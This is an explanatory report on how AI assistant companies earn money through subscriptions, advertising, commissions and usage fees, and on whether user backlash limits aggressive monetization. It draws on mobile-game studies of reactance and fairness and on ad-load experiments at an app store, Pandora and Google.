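# Aggressive monetization of AI assistants and whether user backlash limits it

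## How AI assistants earn money and what counts as aggressive

An AI assistant is a conversational system, built on a large language model, that a company offers to the public. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them to look things up, write, program and get advice, and increasingly to decide what to buy. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users.

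Companies have to earn money from AI assistants, and some ways of doing so set the company's interests against the user's. Aggressive monetization means earning revenue by methods that users experience as exploiting, pressuring or overcharging them. Users may respond with backlash, which ranges from complaining to cancelling a subscription. If enough users leave whenever a company monetizes too aggressively, backlash limits how far commercial incentives can shape an assistant's behaviour. Whether this happens in practice depends a good deal on how the company earns its money.

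### Where the money comes from

Subscriptions are the most familiar source of income. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists its plans for individuals as Free, Go, Plus and Pro. *Artificial Influence* (Burch, 2026), a report for the investment firm Contrary, gives the monthly prices in January 2026 as $8 for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. OpenAI had added a $500 plan by September, according to *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026). ChatGPT passed 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, or about one in twelve weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). That total includes business plans, so the share of ordinary consumers who pay is presumably lower.

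Advertisers pay for a place near the conversation, usually per thousand views or per click. Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed what AI companies had publicly documented about advertising by May 2026 in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. Microsoft places ads below the answers of its assistant, Copilot. Google places them above, below and in some markets inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Meta may use what people tell its assistant to choose the ads they see elsewhere on its platforms, so a conversation can earn advertising money without containing an ad. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising. OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in February 2026, and by August its ad business was on track for $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

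Usage-based charges depend on how much work a model does. They fall mostly on developers and businesses that connect their own software to the model. Most people who chat with an assistant never pay this way, but business customers are very important to AI companies and now bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue.

A commission is a cut of a purchase that the assistant helped bring about. In a 2025 interview that Burch quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of charging a fee of around 2% on things people buy after finding them through ChatGPT, with no payment for placement. Mark Zuckerberg has said that a cut of transactions will fund Muse, Meta's free agent (an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions), according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

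Nobody pays for prolonged use as such, but it adds to revenue from the other sources. More conversations create more places for ads and more chances of a purchase, and a person who opens the assistant every morning is more likely to subscribe than one who opens it twice a year. OpenAI reports that the longer people have had ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the wider the range of tasks they use it for. They may simply find it useful, so a rise in use doesn't show whether the company made the assistant more helpful or more addictive.

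### Why the pressure is strong

A website with an established audience can show one more page for almost nothing, but an AI assistant has to compute every answer, which costs money. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), which draws on leaked financial documents, reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, mainly because of the expense of running the models. In 2025, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion, spent $19.18 billion on research and development, and had an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

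OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI therefore lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the previous quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

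Investors cover the difference, and they expect a return. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a stock market listing until 2027. The company told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, so they are paying about twenty-five times annual sales. That price makes sense only if the company later earns far more. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, is under less pressure. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter, and it can more easily afford to promise not to run ads.

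Dividing OpenAI's entire cost of revenue for 2025 by the 900 million weekly users that TechSpot reports gives a rough cost of $8 per user a year. The figure for free users is probably lower, since paying customers and businesses use the models more heavily. Burch estimates $17 a year, but that calculation uses a loss that covered only six months and also counts research costs. Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year, divided among the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who pay nothing, comes to about 90 cents each.

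A company could close that gap by raising the ad load, meaning the amount of advertising each person sees. At $14.29 per thousand views, the average price Burch gives for Google, earning $8 takes about 560 ads per user per year, or three every two days. At $2 per thousand, the bottom of Burch's range for Pinterest, it takes 4,000, or eleven a day. The company could instead persuade more people to pay, since one Plus subscriber brings in $240 a year, as much as the ads shown to some 270 free users. Commissions also look attractive, because a single $600 hotel booking at Altman's 2% would yield $12, more than a year of ads at the present rate and more than the user costs to serve.

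### What each source of revenue rewards

The classic warning about advertising comes from Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page. In "The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine", the 1998 paper that described their new search engine, they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Simon points out in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* that Google now gets most of its revenue from ads.

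Their argument is about incentives and doesn't assume bad faith. Advertisers, not users, pay for search. The two often want the same thing, since someone who searches for running shoes may be glad to see an ad for them. But when the most useful result isn't the most profitable one, the company loses money by serving the user. It may accept that loss for years, but each disappointing quarter gives it a reason to stop. An assistant has more room to favor the profitable result than a search engine does, because a search page gives people a list to choose from, while an assistant often chooses for them.

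There are also serious arguments for advertising. Burch quotes Zuckerberg's argument that a service for everyone has to be one everyone can afford, and that ads make it free. Qiu and Mei add that people with little time and too much information can benefit when a system shows them a relevant product. But it is hard to tell this kind of help apart from advice with a conflict of interest.

Subscriptions remove the advertiser and make the person asking the question the customer. This fixes much of the problem but creates others. A company that sells upgrades gains if the free version is slightly frustrating. A flat monthly fee also makes heavy users expensive. Burch mentions individual users of coding tools who ran up more than $35,000 of computing in a month on a $200 plan. Such users give the company a reason to shorten answers, switch to a cheaper model or tighten limits. Usage-based charges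 reverse the incentive, because the company earns more from a long-winded answer or an unnecessary extra step.

Under a commission model, the company earns money when the user buys something, so advice to keep an old phone for another year earns it nothing, even if every shop pays the same fee. If the fees differ, the company also has a reason to prefer one seller to another. Two agents from late 2026 show how the same request can be worth different amounts to the company depending on who pays. OpenAI's dots are for paying subscribers, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that they can spot a rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. Muse could do the same job for free, but Meta would earn its commission only if the search ended in a transaction. This comparison doesn't show how either agent behaves.

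If a company earns more when people use its assistant for longer, it benefits from whatever keeps them talking, whether that is good answers, flattery, or ending each reply with another question.

### Ads, access and answers

Suppose a woman on a free plan asks an assistant to find a quiet hotel in Lisbon for three nights at under $200 a night. The company can make money from her question by changing what surrounds the answer, her access to it, or the answer itself.

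A company can leave its assistant's answer unchanged and put an ad for a hotel chain underneath. The user may find the ad irritating, but she can see it and skip it, and she gets the same recommendation she would have got without it.

A company can put part of its AI assistant behind a paywall, which users must pay to get past. The assistant might name three hotels and then tell a user that comparing live prices requires a paid plan. The answer is honest but incomplete, and the user knows that something is missing and how much it costs to get it.

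Or the company can change the answer. The assistant might put a hotel that pays a commission at the top of the list, or describe it a little more warmly than the others. This is commercial steering, which means favouring a paying party's product inside the assistant's own recommendation. The company might also tune the assistant's style to keep her chatting about Lisbon long after she has what she needs, which involves no advertiser.

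Qiu and Mei offer a definition that makes the idea of a changed answer more exact. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences and c the context of the conversation. Commercial influence is then

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c),

where P is the probability that the assistant recommends x (or the user selects it), do(π) means that the company or someone else has intervened for commercial reasons, and do(∅) means that nobody has. If 20 out of 100 people with her question would hear about a certain hotel without the intervention, and 35 hear about it with the intervention, the influence is 15 percentage points. The definition also covers subtler interventions than naming a product, such as framing a whole category favourably or shifting a person's tastes over many conversations. The awkward part is the subtracted term. The woman sees one answer, and she has no way of seeing the one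 she would have got otherwise.

Simon places advertising formats on a spectrum from obvious to hidden. The major companies have so far documented only formats near the obvious end, with labelled ads that users can tell apart from the answer. Altman makes the same distinction, saying in 2025 that it would be a "trust-destroying moment" if OpenAI altered the model's output in favour of whoever paid more.

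The boundaries blur a little. The topic of a conversation can determine which ad appears beside it, and a limit on access can make answers worse if the company quietly moves free users to a weaker model. But the distinction matters for backlash, because both the definition of aggressive monetization and marketing researchers' survey measure of it are based on what users experience. A pop-up that annoys everybody therefore counts as aggressive even if it costs them nothing, while a steered recommendation that costs someone $100 doesn't count until someone finds out.

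### What backlash needs in order to work

Backlash restrains a company only when users notice a monetization practice, mind it enough to act, can switch to another product or make their complaints heard, and their response costs the company more than the practice earns.

The woman looking for a hotel will notice an ad or a paywall at once, but she will probably not notice steering, since a steered recommendation reads like any other. She may not mind a hotel ad under a question about hotels, because she may see it as a fair exchange for a free service or find it mildly useful. Many people who complain about ads do nothing further. If she wants to leave, she needs another assistant that is about as good and doesn't do the same thing, and she has to give up whatever the old one has stored about her. If she would rather stay and complain, she needs someone with influence over the company to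 listen, perhaps a journalist or a regulator.

Assistants differ most from older free services in what the company loses when a user leaves. A search engine company loses the advertising revenue and saves almost nothing, whereas an assistant company also stops paying for a free user's computing. On the rough figures above, a free user brings in about 90 cents a year from ads and may cost several dollars to serve, so the departure could improve this year's accounts. The company does lose the chance to sell that user a subscription or earn a commission later, and it has a smaller audience to show to advertisers and investors. When a Plus subscriber cancels, the company immediately loses revenue of $240 a year.

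## Why users resent monetization: unfairness and reactance

Researchers have studied resentment of monetization most closely in mobile games, which had to make money from a free product long before AI assistants did. A free-to-play game costs nothing to download and earns its revenue from in-app purchases, such as virtual coins or better weapons. In *To pay or not to pay*, Salehudin and Alpert (2021) report that only 5% of app users make any in-app purchase, and they study why the rest refuse.

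### What players complain about

Salehudin and Alpert (2021) collected 4,092 comments from review sites and social media pages where people discuss in-app purchases for their paper *What Causes Users' Unwillingness to Spend Money for in-App Purchases*. They sorted the comments into themes with text-analysis software, then interviewed 18 active players to check the themes, with ten sessions in which players thought aloud. The responses were mostly hostile. Players disagreed about what "free-to-play" should mean, and many thought the whole business model was unfair.

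Salehudin and Alpert combined five complaints from the interviews into a measure they called perceived aggressive monetization. Baskara, who reused the measure in a thesis on Indonesian players, defines it as a user's impression that an app's business model puts profit too far ahead of users' well-being. The questionnaire has three statements for each complaint, and people rate how much they agree with each statement. The table gives Baskara's version of the statements, slightly shortened, with average scores from the main survey as reported in Salehudin's 2022 presentation slides, *Perceived Aggressive Monetization*.

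| Complaint | What players meant | Statements about the purchases on offer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulativeness | The publisher adjusts the game's difficulty so that people buy more | They are manipulative; try to take advantage of users; are insecure | 4.66 |
| Addictiveness | Players spend more and more, compulsively, the further they get | They are addictive; make the user dependent; make the user spend increasing amounts | 4.69 |
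| Riskiness | Players pay for a random reward and will probably not get the one they want | They are too risky; have uncertain outcomes; are like gambling | 3.93 |
| Intrusiveness | Offers pop up uninvited at bad moments | They are intrusive; interfering; distracting | 4.19 |
| Overpricing | Items cost far too much, such as a $99 starter pack | They are overpriced; not worth the money; unreasonably priced | 4.97 |

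The overall average was 4.52 on a scale that seems to run from 1 to 7, which suggests mild annoyance more than fury. Price bothered people most.

The five complaints add up to the score, so a game can score high without having all of them. It might be overpriced but never interrupt anyone. Two products with the same score can therefore annoy people for different reasons, and a company that fixes one complaint may not fix the others.

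Other researchers have heard similar complaints from players. For *Predatory monetisation*, Petrovskaya and Zendle asked 1,104 players to describe a transaction they had found misleading, aggressive or unfair, and sorted the answers into 35 techniques. Because they asked for bad experiences, their results are better evidence of the range of complaints than of how common each one is.

In Salehudin's analysis, the complaints fall into two groups, each explained by a different theory. Manipulativeness, addictiveness and intrusiveness mostly go together as threats to the player's freedom, while riskiness and overpricing go together as threats to fairness. Manipulativeness also partly belongs to the fairness group.

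### Reactance, or wanting a freedom back

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of psychological reactance in 1966. According to the theory, when someone threatens or removes a freedom that people believe they have, they feel driven to get it back. They may do the forbidden thing anyway, turn on whoever is responsible, or want the lost option more. How strongly they react depends on how sure they were of the freedom, how much it matters to them, how serious the threat is, and whether they expect to lose other freedoms.

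Reactance requires a freedom that people think they already have. A customer who sees a price on a box doesn't expect to take it home for free, so the price takes nothing away. But someone who has played a free game for three weeks and then reaches a level that is almost impossible without a purchase may feel that the publisher has taken something away. Salehudin and Alpert make this argument about players who believed they could choose to play for free.

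Psychologists usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, according to *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters*, a 2026 study of young parents that reviews the earlier work. The effects are real but modest. Yu-kai Chou, a game-design consultant, cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Li and Shi that found correlations of 0.20 between a threat to freedom and reactance, and −0.23 between reactance and persuasion. Correlations of that size account for about 5% of the variation between people, so a pop-up that infuriates some users will barely bother many others.

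Intrusive marketing is a likely source of reactance, and Leszczyńska tested how people judge it in *Defining the Boundaries of Marketing Influence*. Each participant in a nationally representative sample read one of twelve scenarios about a dating app. The app either had a neutral design, as a control, or used one of three tactics: nagging people with repeated pop-ups, designing the screen to favour one option, or making a choice easy to make and hard to undo. The user's decision could be harmless, reduce the user's privacy or cost money. Participants rated how much the scenario threatened the user's freedom of choice and, a few days later, whether it was morally acceptable.

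Participants in Leszczyńska's study judged practices that put privacy at risk to be worse than harmless ones. They also condemned some tactics more than the neutral design, whether or not those tactics led to harm. People can evidently object to pressure that doesn't harm them, so an ad beside an assistant's answer could annoy users without making the answer worse. But the participants were judging a described situation as outsiders, and Leszczyńska did not observe whether anyone deleted an app.

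*The Dynamic Reactance Interaction* (2015) covers medical advice, which is closer to what an assistant does. Participants took the role of a doctor or a patient, and some faced a partner with a vested interest in the choice of treatment. Patients pressed to have an injection by such a partner showed the most reactance. The combination of role and vested interest explained about 23% of the variation in hostile intentions toward the partner, but only 4% of the variation in how much less attractive the injection became.

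Those patients knew about the conflict of interest, whereas a user who is unaware of an assistant's conflict has no reason to react to it. Researchers have since measured reactance in people who learned only afterwards that an assistant had steered them, and in users of companion chatbots.

### Fairness, or breaking an expectation

People also resent a price that they could easily afford and are free to refuse. The best-known explanation comes from *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986). The researchers telephoned residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked them to judge the actions of various firms. In one example, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard this story, 82% called it unfair.

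Most respondents judged the new price of shovels against a reference transaction, not by whether demand had risen, as an economist might. The reference transaction is the set of terms they had come to regard as normal, usually the most recent ones. In Kahneman and colleagues' account, customers feel entitled to those terms and accept that the firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm breaks this rule when it increases its profit by making customers worse off than the reference, but not when it passes on a higher cost. When the wholesale price of lettuce rose by 30 cents, 79% accepted a grocer's raising the retail price by the same amount.

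For someone who used ChatGPT for free before February 2026, the reference transaction was an assistant with no ads. On this theory, ads should feel like a loss to that person, even though they still pay nothing. OpenAI has the kind of excuse people accept, since it loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns, but the excuse may not cover all of its losses. Respondents allowed a firm to protect itself only against losses on the transaction in question, and thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent to replace income lost elsewhere. By the same logic, free users might tolerate ads that pay for their own answers but object to ads that pay for research on the next model, which is a much larger expense for OpenAI. The theory is also harder to apply to OpenAI because it assumes a firm has a normal profit to defend, and OpenAI has yet to make one.

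How a price increase is presented strongly affects whether people think it is fair. When a car dealer began charging $200 above list price for a scarce model, 71% of respondents called it unfair. Only 42% did when a dealer ended a $200 discount, although buyers faced the same increase. A company that had described its ad-free service from the start as an introductory offer would probably meet less resentment than one that let people think it was permanent. Sparing existing customers should also help. Respondents were far more willing to accept lower pay for a new employee than a pay cut for the current one, and many made a similar distinction between new and existing tenants.

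Respondents objected most to a landlord who raised the rent by an extra $40 a month after learning that a tenant had taken a job nearby and was therefore unlikely to move. Of those asked, 91% called this unfair. An AI assistant company would be doing something very similar if it charged people more because their files and habits tied them to the product.

Some people will give up money to punish unfairness. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which about three-quarters of students chose to split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly, rather than split $12 with one who hadn't. In a survey about a drugstore that raised its prices when a competitor temporarily had to close, 68% of respondents said they would switch to another shop five minutes further away. They might not actually do so, and five minutes is a small inconvenience.

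Less encouragingly, the reference can move. Kahneman and colleagues warn that terms people first see as unfair "may in time acquire the status of a reference transaction". Herz and Taubinsky, in *What Makes a Price Fair*, later confirmed experimentally that buyers used to high prices are more likely to think them fair. Outrage at the first ad in an assistant may therefore be a poor guide to how people will feel after two years of ads, especially if the company adds them gradually. Users who join after the ads arrive will never have known the ad-free version. Competitors can also move the reference, because people object less to a price rise when other firms have raised their prices first.

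### Whether people pay and how much they pay

Salehudin and Alpert tested their measure on 527 adults in the United States and 526 in Australia who had played free-to-play games for at least half an hour a day over the past week. About 70% had spent nothing. Ordinary regression is poorly suited to such data because a single line fitted through hundreds of zeros and a few very large sums describes neither group well.

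They used a hurdle model instead. It treats spending as two decisions, each with its own equation. A person first has to get over the hurdle of paying anything at all, and only then does the amount come into it. In simplified form:

P(person pays) = g(a₀ + a₁M + a₂F + a₃W + a₄T + a₅C)

amount, for those who pay = b₀ + b₁M + b₂F + b₃W + b₄T + b₅(W × C) + error

M is perceived aggressive monetization, F is perceived fairness, W is the most the person is willing to spend in a week, T is time spent playing and C is self-control. The function g turns the sum in brackets into a probability. Multiplying the probability of paying by the expected amount gives the average revenue per player.

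Salehudin and Alpert separated the decision to pay at all from the decision of how much to spend, and found that players' attitudes toward the monetization predicted only the first. Players were less likely to pay anything if they saw the monetization as aggressive, and more likely if they saw it as fair. How much the payers spent depended on how long they played and how much they were willing to spend, and self-control weakened the link between willingness and actual spending. Salehudin and Alpert conclude that people decide fairly deliberately whether to become customers, then spend more impulsively once they are.

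Salehudin's estimate for the effect of aggressive monetization is 0.87, which is probably an odds ratio, meaning that each extra point on the scale multiplies the odds of paying by that amount. If 30% of players pay, one more point of perceived aggression lowers that to about 27%. A publisher whose new tactic raised the score by a point would still earn more if the tactic also made the remaining payers spend over about 10% more. The full loss of payers may be somewhat larger, since aggressive monetization also makes people think a game is less fair, and the model estimates the effect of fairness separately.

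In a follow-up experiment, Salehudin and Alpert asked 264 players how much they would pay for particular offers, including loot boxes, which are purchases with random contents. They randomly varied whether an offer cost $4.99 or $49.99, whether the price appeared in real money or in the game's own gems, and whether the offer stated the odds of each reward. Players who thought an offer was aggressive were again less likely to be willing to pay the asking price, but how aggressive they thought it was didn't predict how much more than that price they would pay.

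Players would pay more relative to the asking price for small offers than for large ones, and for loot boxes priced in gems than for those priced in dollars. An assistant company might benefit in the same way by selling credits instead of quoting dollar amounts. The effect of stating the odds is doubtful. Salehudin and Alpert reported in their 2021 summary that it made people willing to pay more for loot boxes, but Salehudin rejected that hypothesis in his slides from the following year.

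None of this proves that aggressive monetization stops people from paying. Players who never intended to pay may call the prices outrageous because that sounds better than admitting they don't want to spend money. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it randomized features of the offers and measured only how aggressive people found them.

The later uses of the scale that are easiest to find are Indonesian. *The influence of perceived aggressive monetization on mobile gamers' in-app purchase behavior* (Baskara, Jimmy and Natalia, 2025) surveyed 264 people and found that the scale predicted how much players were willing to spend, while self-control did not. This supports the scale's usefulness in another country but doesn't replicate the central result. Baskara's thesis, which has the same design, recruited only people who had already bought something in a game, so it can't show what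 stops others from paying.

### How a few heavy spenders can carry a game

A game can do well even if most players resent its monetization and refuse to pay, because its revenue never depended on most players. Salehudin groups the survey respondents by weekly spending, using the game industry's nautical slang and adding two names for people who pay nothing. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

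| Group | Share of respondents | Average spent per week | Average willing to spend | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales (over $100) | 0.8% | $159.50 | $120.12 | 26% |
| Dolphins ($30.01 to $100) | 2.8% | $44.78 | $33.86 | 26% |
| Minnows (up to $30) | 26.4% | $8.85 | $16.47 | 48% |
| Remoras (nothing yet) | 32.3% | $0 | $10.93 | 0% |
| Barnacles (nothing ever) | 37.8% | $0 | $0 | 0% |

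Fewer than 4% of the players supplied about half the money. Suppose a publisher adopts a tactic so irritating that half the low spenders ("minnows") stop paying, but the medium and high spenders ("dolphins" and "whales") spend 50% more. The game loses 44% of its paying customers, but its revenue rises by about 2%. Salehudin and Alpert cite industry figures in which spending is even more concentrated, with the top tenth of payers accounting for 70% of purchases.

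The whales and dolphins also spend more than they say they are willing to, by about $39 a week for the whales, so their spending doesn't show that they are content. In an article on Therapy Toronto, researchers likewise found that the highest-spending 10% of players accounted for most of the money, and that gaming and gambling disorders seemed to be more common among them. A business can evidently draw much of its income from customers who would prefer to spend less.

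Salehudin and Alpert think this strategy is short-sighted. They call it overfishing because the publisher drives away free players and small spenders, and eventually burns out the whales too. Their data give some support to a gentler approach. If every remora paid $10.93 a week, the average they say they would pay, revenue would rise by more than 70%, though people tend to overstate in surveys what they would spend. Salehudin is more equivocal in the slides, conceding that a game aimed at big spenders "could probably get away with aggressive monetisation" as long as they kept playing. The evidence on this point is thin either way, since 0.8% of 1,053 respondents is about eight people.

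### From games to assistants

Nobody appears to have surveyed users of AI assistants with the fifteen statements, so applying them to assistants is an inference. Intrusiveness carries over easily, since an ad or upgrade prompt can appear while someone is asking about a worrying symptom. So does overpricing, although free rivals may make people expect a lower price than they would for a game. Players who complained of manipulation meant that the publisher had made the free game worse so that they would pay to avoid the problems, and an assistant company could do the same by keeping its free version weaker than it needs to be. The company could also steer the assistant's recommendations, which has no real equivalent in the game studies.

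Addictiveness applies less neatly to assistants, because players worried about spending more and more, whereas a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same however attached they become. The closest matches are an assistant that keeps people talking for longer than they meant to, and a usage-based plan that charges people more as they come to rely on it. Usage-based plans also share some of the riskiness of loot boxes, because users don't know whether an attempt at a programming task will succeed, and they pay for it even if it fails.

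The heavy-spender argument depends on the kind of revenue. A heavy spender in a game can buy unlimited virtual coins, which cost the publisher almost nothing to produce. A subscriber to an assistant pays at most a fixed fee, and a constant user may cost the company more than that. So a company that sells flat subscriptions can't easily make up for thousands of lost customers by getting more money from a few enthusiasts. Usage-based charges make that more feasible, mainly among businesses, where the person who finds the product irritating often isn't the one who decides whether to keep paying.

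The greatest difficulty is that people can refuse to pay without leaving. Every respondent in the main survey was still playing for at least half an hour a day, including the 70% who paid nothing. The sample left out anyone who had quit, so the survey can't show how many people aggressive monetization drives away. Resentful players have other options, too. *Mobile games* (2019), which analysed YouTube videos and store reviews, found that responses to in-app purchases ranged from putting up with them to finding ways around them.

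The distinction matters more with advertising, because the advertiser pays for the user's attention and the user never has to decide to spend money. When a player resents a game and keeps their money, the publisher loses a sale. But a free user who resents an assistant's ads and keeps asking it questions earns the company as much as one who doesn't mind them.

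## How many users must leave before more advertising loses money

Free users who resent ads cost a company money only when they leave or use the product less. The company can lose some usage without losing money because the people who stay see more ads. Simple arithmetic shows how much usage it can lose, and several large experiments show how close the actual drop in usage comes to that limit.

### The break-even rule

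Suppose a company earns r from each of its N users. It then shows more ads, which raises revenue per remaining user by a fraction g and drives away a fraction L of the users. Total revenue goes from Nr to N(1 − L) × r(1 + g). The extra ads therefore pay as long as

(1 + g)(1 − L) > 1,

and the company breaks even when

L = g / (1 + g).

If the extra ads raise revenue per user by 10%, the company can lose 9.1% of its users before it is worse off. It can lose a third of its users if the ads raise revenue per user by 50%, and half if they double it.

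People can also cut back without leaving. Someone who opens the product half as often sees half as many ads, so L can also represent lost usage.

### Free users who cost more than they earn

The rule so far leaves out the cost of serving users, which matters a good deal for an AI assistant. If each user costs c to serve, profit goes from N(r − c) to N(1 − L)(r(1 + g) − c). When users earn more than they cost, the break-even loss becomes

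L = gr / (r(1 + g) − c).

The break-even number of departures is higher than before because the company also stops paying to serve each user who leaves. When users cost the company more than it earns from them, there is no break-even point, and extra ads improve its accounts however many people leave.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each of a million free users brings in $1 a year from ads and costs $3 a year to serve. The extra ads raise annual revenue per user to $1.40.

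| | Before | After, if 20% leave | After, if 50% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 500,000 |
| Ad revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,120,000 | $700,000 |
| Ad revenue minus serving costs | −$2,000,000 | −$1,280,000 | −$800,000 |
| The same, plus $4 per user from future subscriptions | $2,000,000 | $1,920,000 | $1,200,000 |

Losing half the users cuts ad revenue by 30% but gives the best result in the third row after subtracting serving costs. Losing every user would be better still. The third row must therefore omit some of the value of free users, since otherwise no company would offer a free plan. The last row assumes that one free user in 50 eventually subscribes and that each subscriber is worth $200 in profit, which adds $4 per user. With that included, the extra advertising breaks even if about 17% of users leave, and the company is slightly worse off if 20% leave.

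ChatGPT's free users probably also cost OpenAI more than they bring in, based on the rough figures given earlier. How much losing them would hurt OpenAI therefore depends heavily on how many it expects to pay later. That expectation is a guess, and a company short of money may be tempted to give it little weight.

Users who leave may also discourage their friends from joining, which slows the product's growth. Costs of this kind mean that fewer users have to leave before more advertising loses money, but they appear late and are hard to trace to any one change in the number of ads.

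### One to six ads in an app store

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, measured both sides of this trade-off at an Android app store in an Asian country. The store normally showed one ad above its search results. For 66 days from September 2023, it showed randomly chosen users two, three, four, five or six ads instead. The experiment covered just over five million people, half of whom kept the usual single ad. Advertisers paid only when someone installed their app.

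| Ads per search | Revenue per user (disguised units) | Apps installed per user | Users who searched on an average day | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.72 | 3.19 | 4.95% | 5.14 |
| 2 | 41.61 | 3.15 | 4.92% | 5.16 |
| 3 | 44.54 | 3.13 | 4.89% | 5.30 |
| 4 | 46.39 | 3.10 | 4.87% | 5.31 |
| 5 | 49.47 | 3.06 | 4.85% | 5.28 |
| 6 | 51.18 | 3.03 | 4.84% | 5.31 |

Going from one ad to six raised revenue per user by 43%, while the share of people searching on an average day fell by only 2.2%. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan divided revenue by everyone assigned to a group, including people who stopped coming, so the 43% already accounts for the fall in use during the test. The store would have to lose a further 30% of its use afterwards to cancel the gain.

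People in the six-ad group installed 5% fewer apps, evidently because they were finding less of what they wanted. They also searched 3.3% more, probably because they had to try again, and they saw another set of ads with each new search. Revenue per search rose by about 39%, and the extra searches accounted for the rest of the 43% increase in revenue, so a small part of the gain apparently came from the store being harder to use.

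Extra ads had diminishing returns. The second ad raised revenue by 16%, but the sixth added only 3.5% to what five ads earned, and a further 3.3% fall in use would have cancelled that increase. A company that applies the rule to its total gain could therefore fail to notice that its latest ad is losing money.

The store also has more than 70% of its market, so annoyed users had few other places to go. The same six ads might have driven away many more people in a market with good alternatives.

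### Why short tests understate the harm

In the groups with four or more ads, daily use fell gradually over the 66 days, which suggests that the full effect had yet to appear. Pandora, an internet radio service, ran a test long enough to see it, from June 2014 to April 2016. It varied the number of ad breaks per hour and ads per break for nine groups of listeners, and compared them with a larger group that got the usual amount. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed the results for almost 35 million people in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. Pandora couldn't sell every slot, so the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

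By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%. Less than a fifth of this drop came from people listening less on the days they listened. The rest came about equally from people who listened on fewer days and people who had stopped altogether. Someone who has put music on for the drive to work will usually sit through another ad, but may be less inclined to open the app the next day.

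The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, and Goli and colleagues estimate that a test of a month or two would have found only a third of it. People need time to notice a change in the number of ads per hour because it isn't posted like a price. Listening to a particular service is also a habit that fades slowly.

Even the full effect was much smaller than the break-even loss. The group with the most ads heard 84% more of them per hour than the group with the fewest, and listened 4.5% less. If each ad had sold for the same price, Pandora could have lost about 46% of its listening before the extra ads stopped increasing revenue. The comparison is rough because Pandora didn't let the researchers discuss its costs and benefits, and because the test changed ads only in the mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening. If the app store's 2.2% fall in use also tripled over time, it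 would reach 6.6%, still far below 30%.

The delay may not be universal. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For some of them, the extension hid ads, cutting the number they saw by 82%. These users spent only 6% more time on Facebook over six weeks, and the effect on their engagement was still small after nineteen weeks. But that is much shorter than the year-long delay at Pandora, and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

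More ads also led some Pandora listeners to buy its ad-free plan, which cost $4.99 a month. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a subscription by 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points, so Pandora lost more than two listeners for each subscriber it gained. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, and younger listeners were more likely to leave.

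Pandora's ordinary records wrongly suggested that more ads led to fewer subscriptions. A short experiment could also mislead a company. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2024), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, found that the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. A company that tested its ads for half a year would see nearly all the new subscribers but not all the lost listening, and would probably choose to show too many ads.

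### When users stay but stop looking at the ads

People can also respond to ads by ignoring them, which Google's engineers call ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how they measured it in Google's search results. They showed one group more ads than another for some months, then showed both groups the same pages. The pages had to match because a group that sees more ads has more to click on. If the people who had seen more ads now clicked less, they must have learned to ignore ads.

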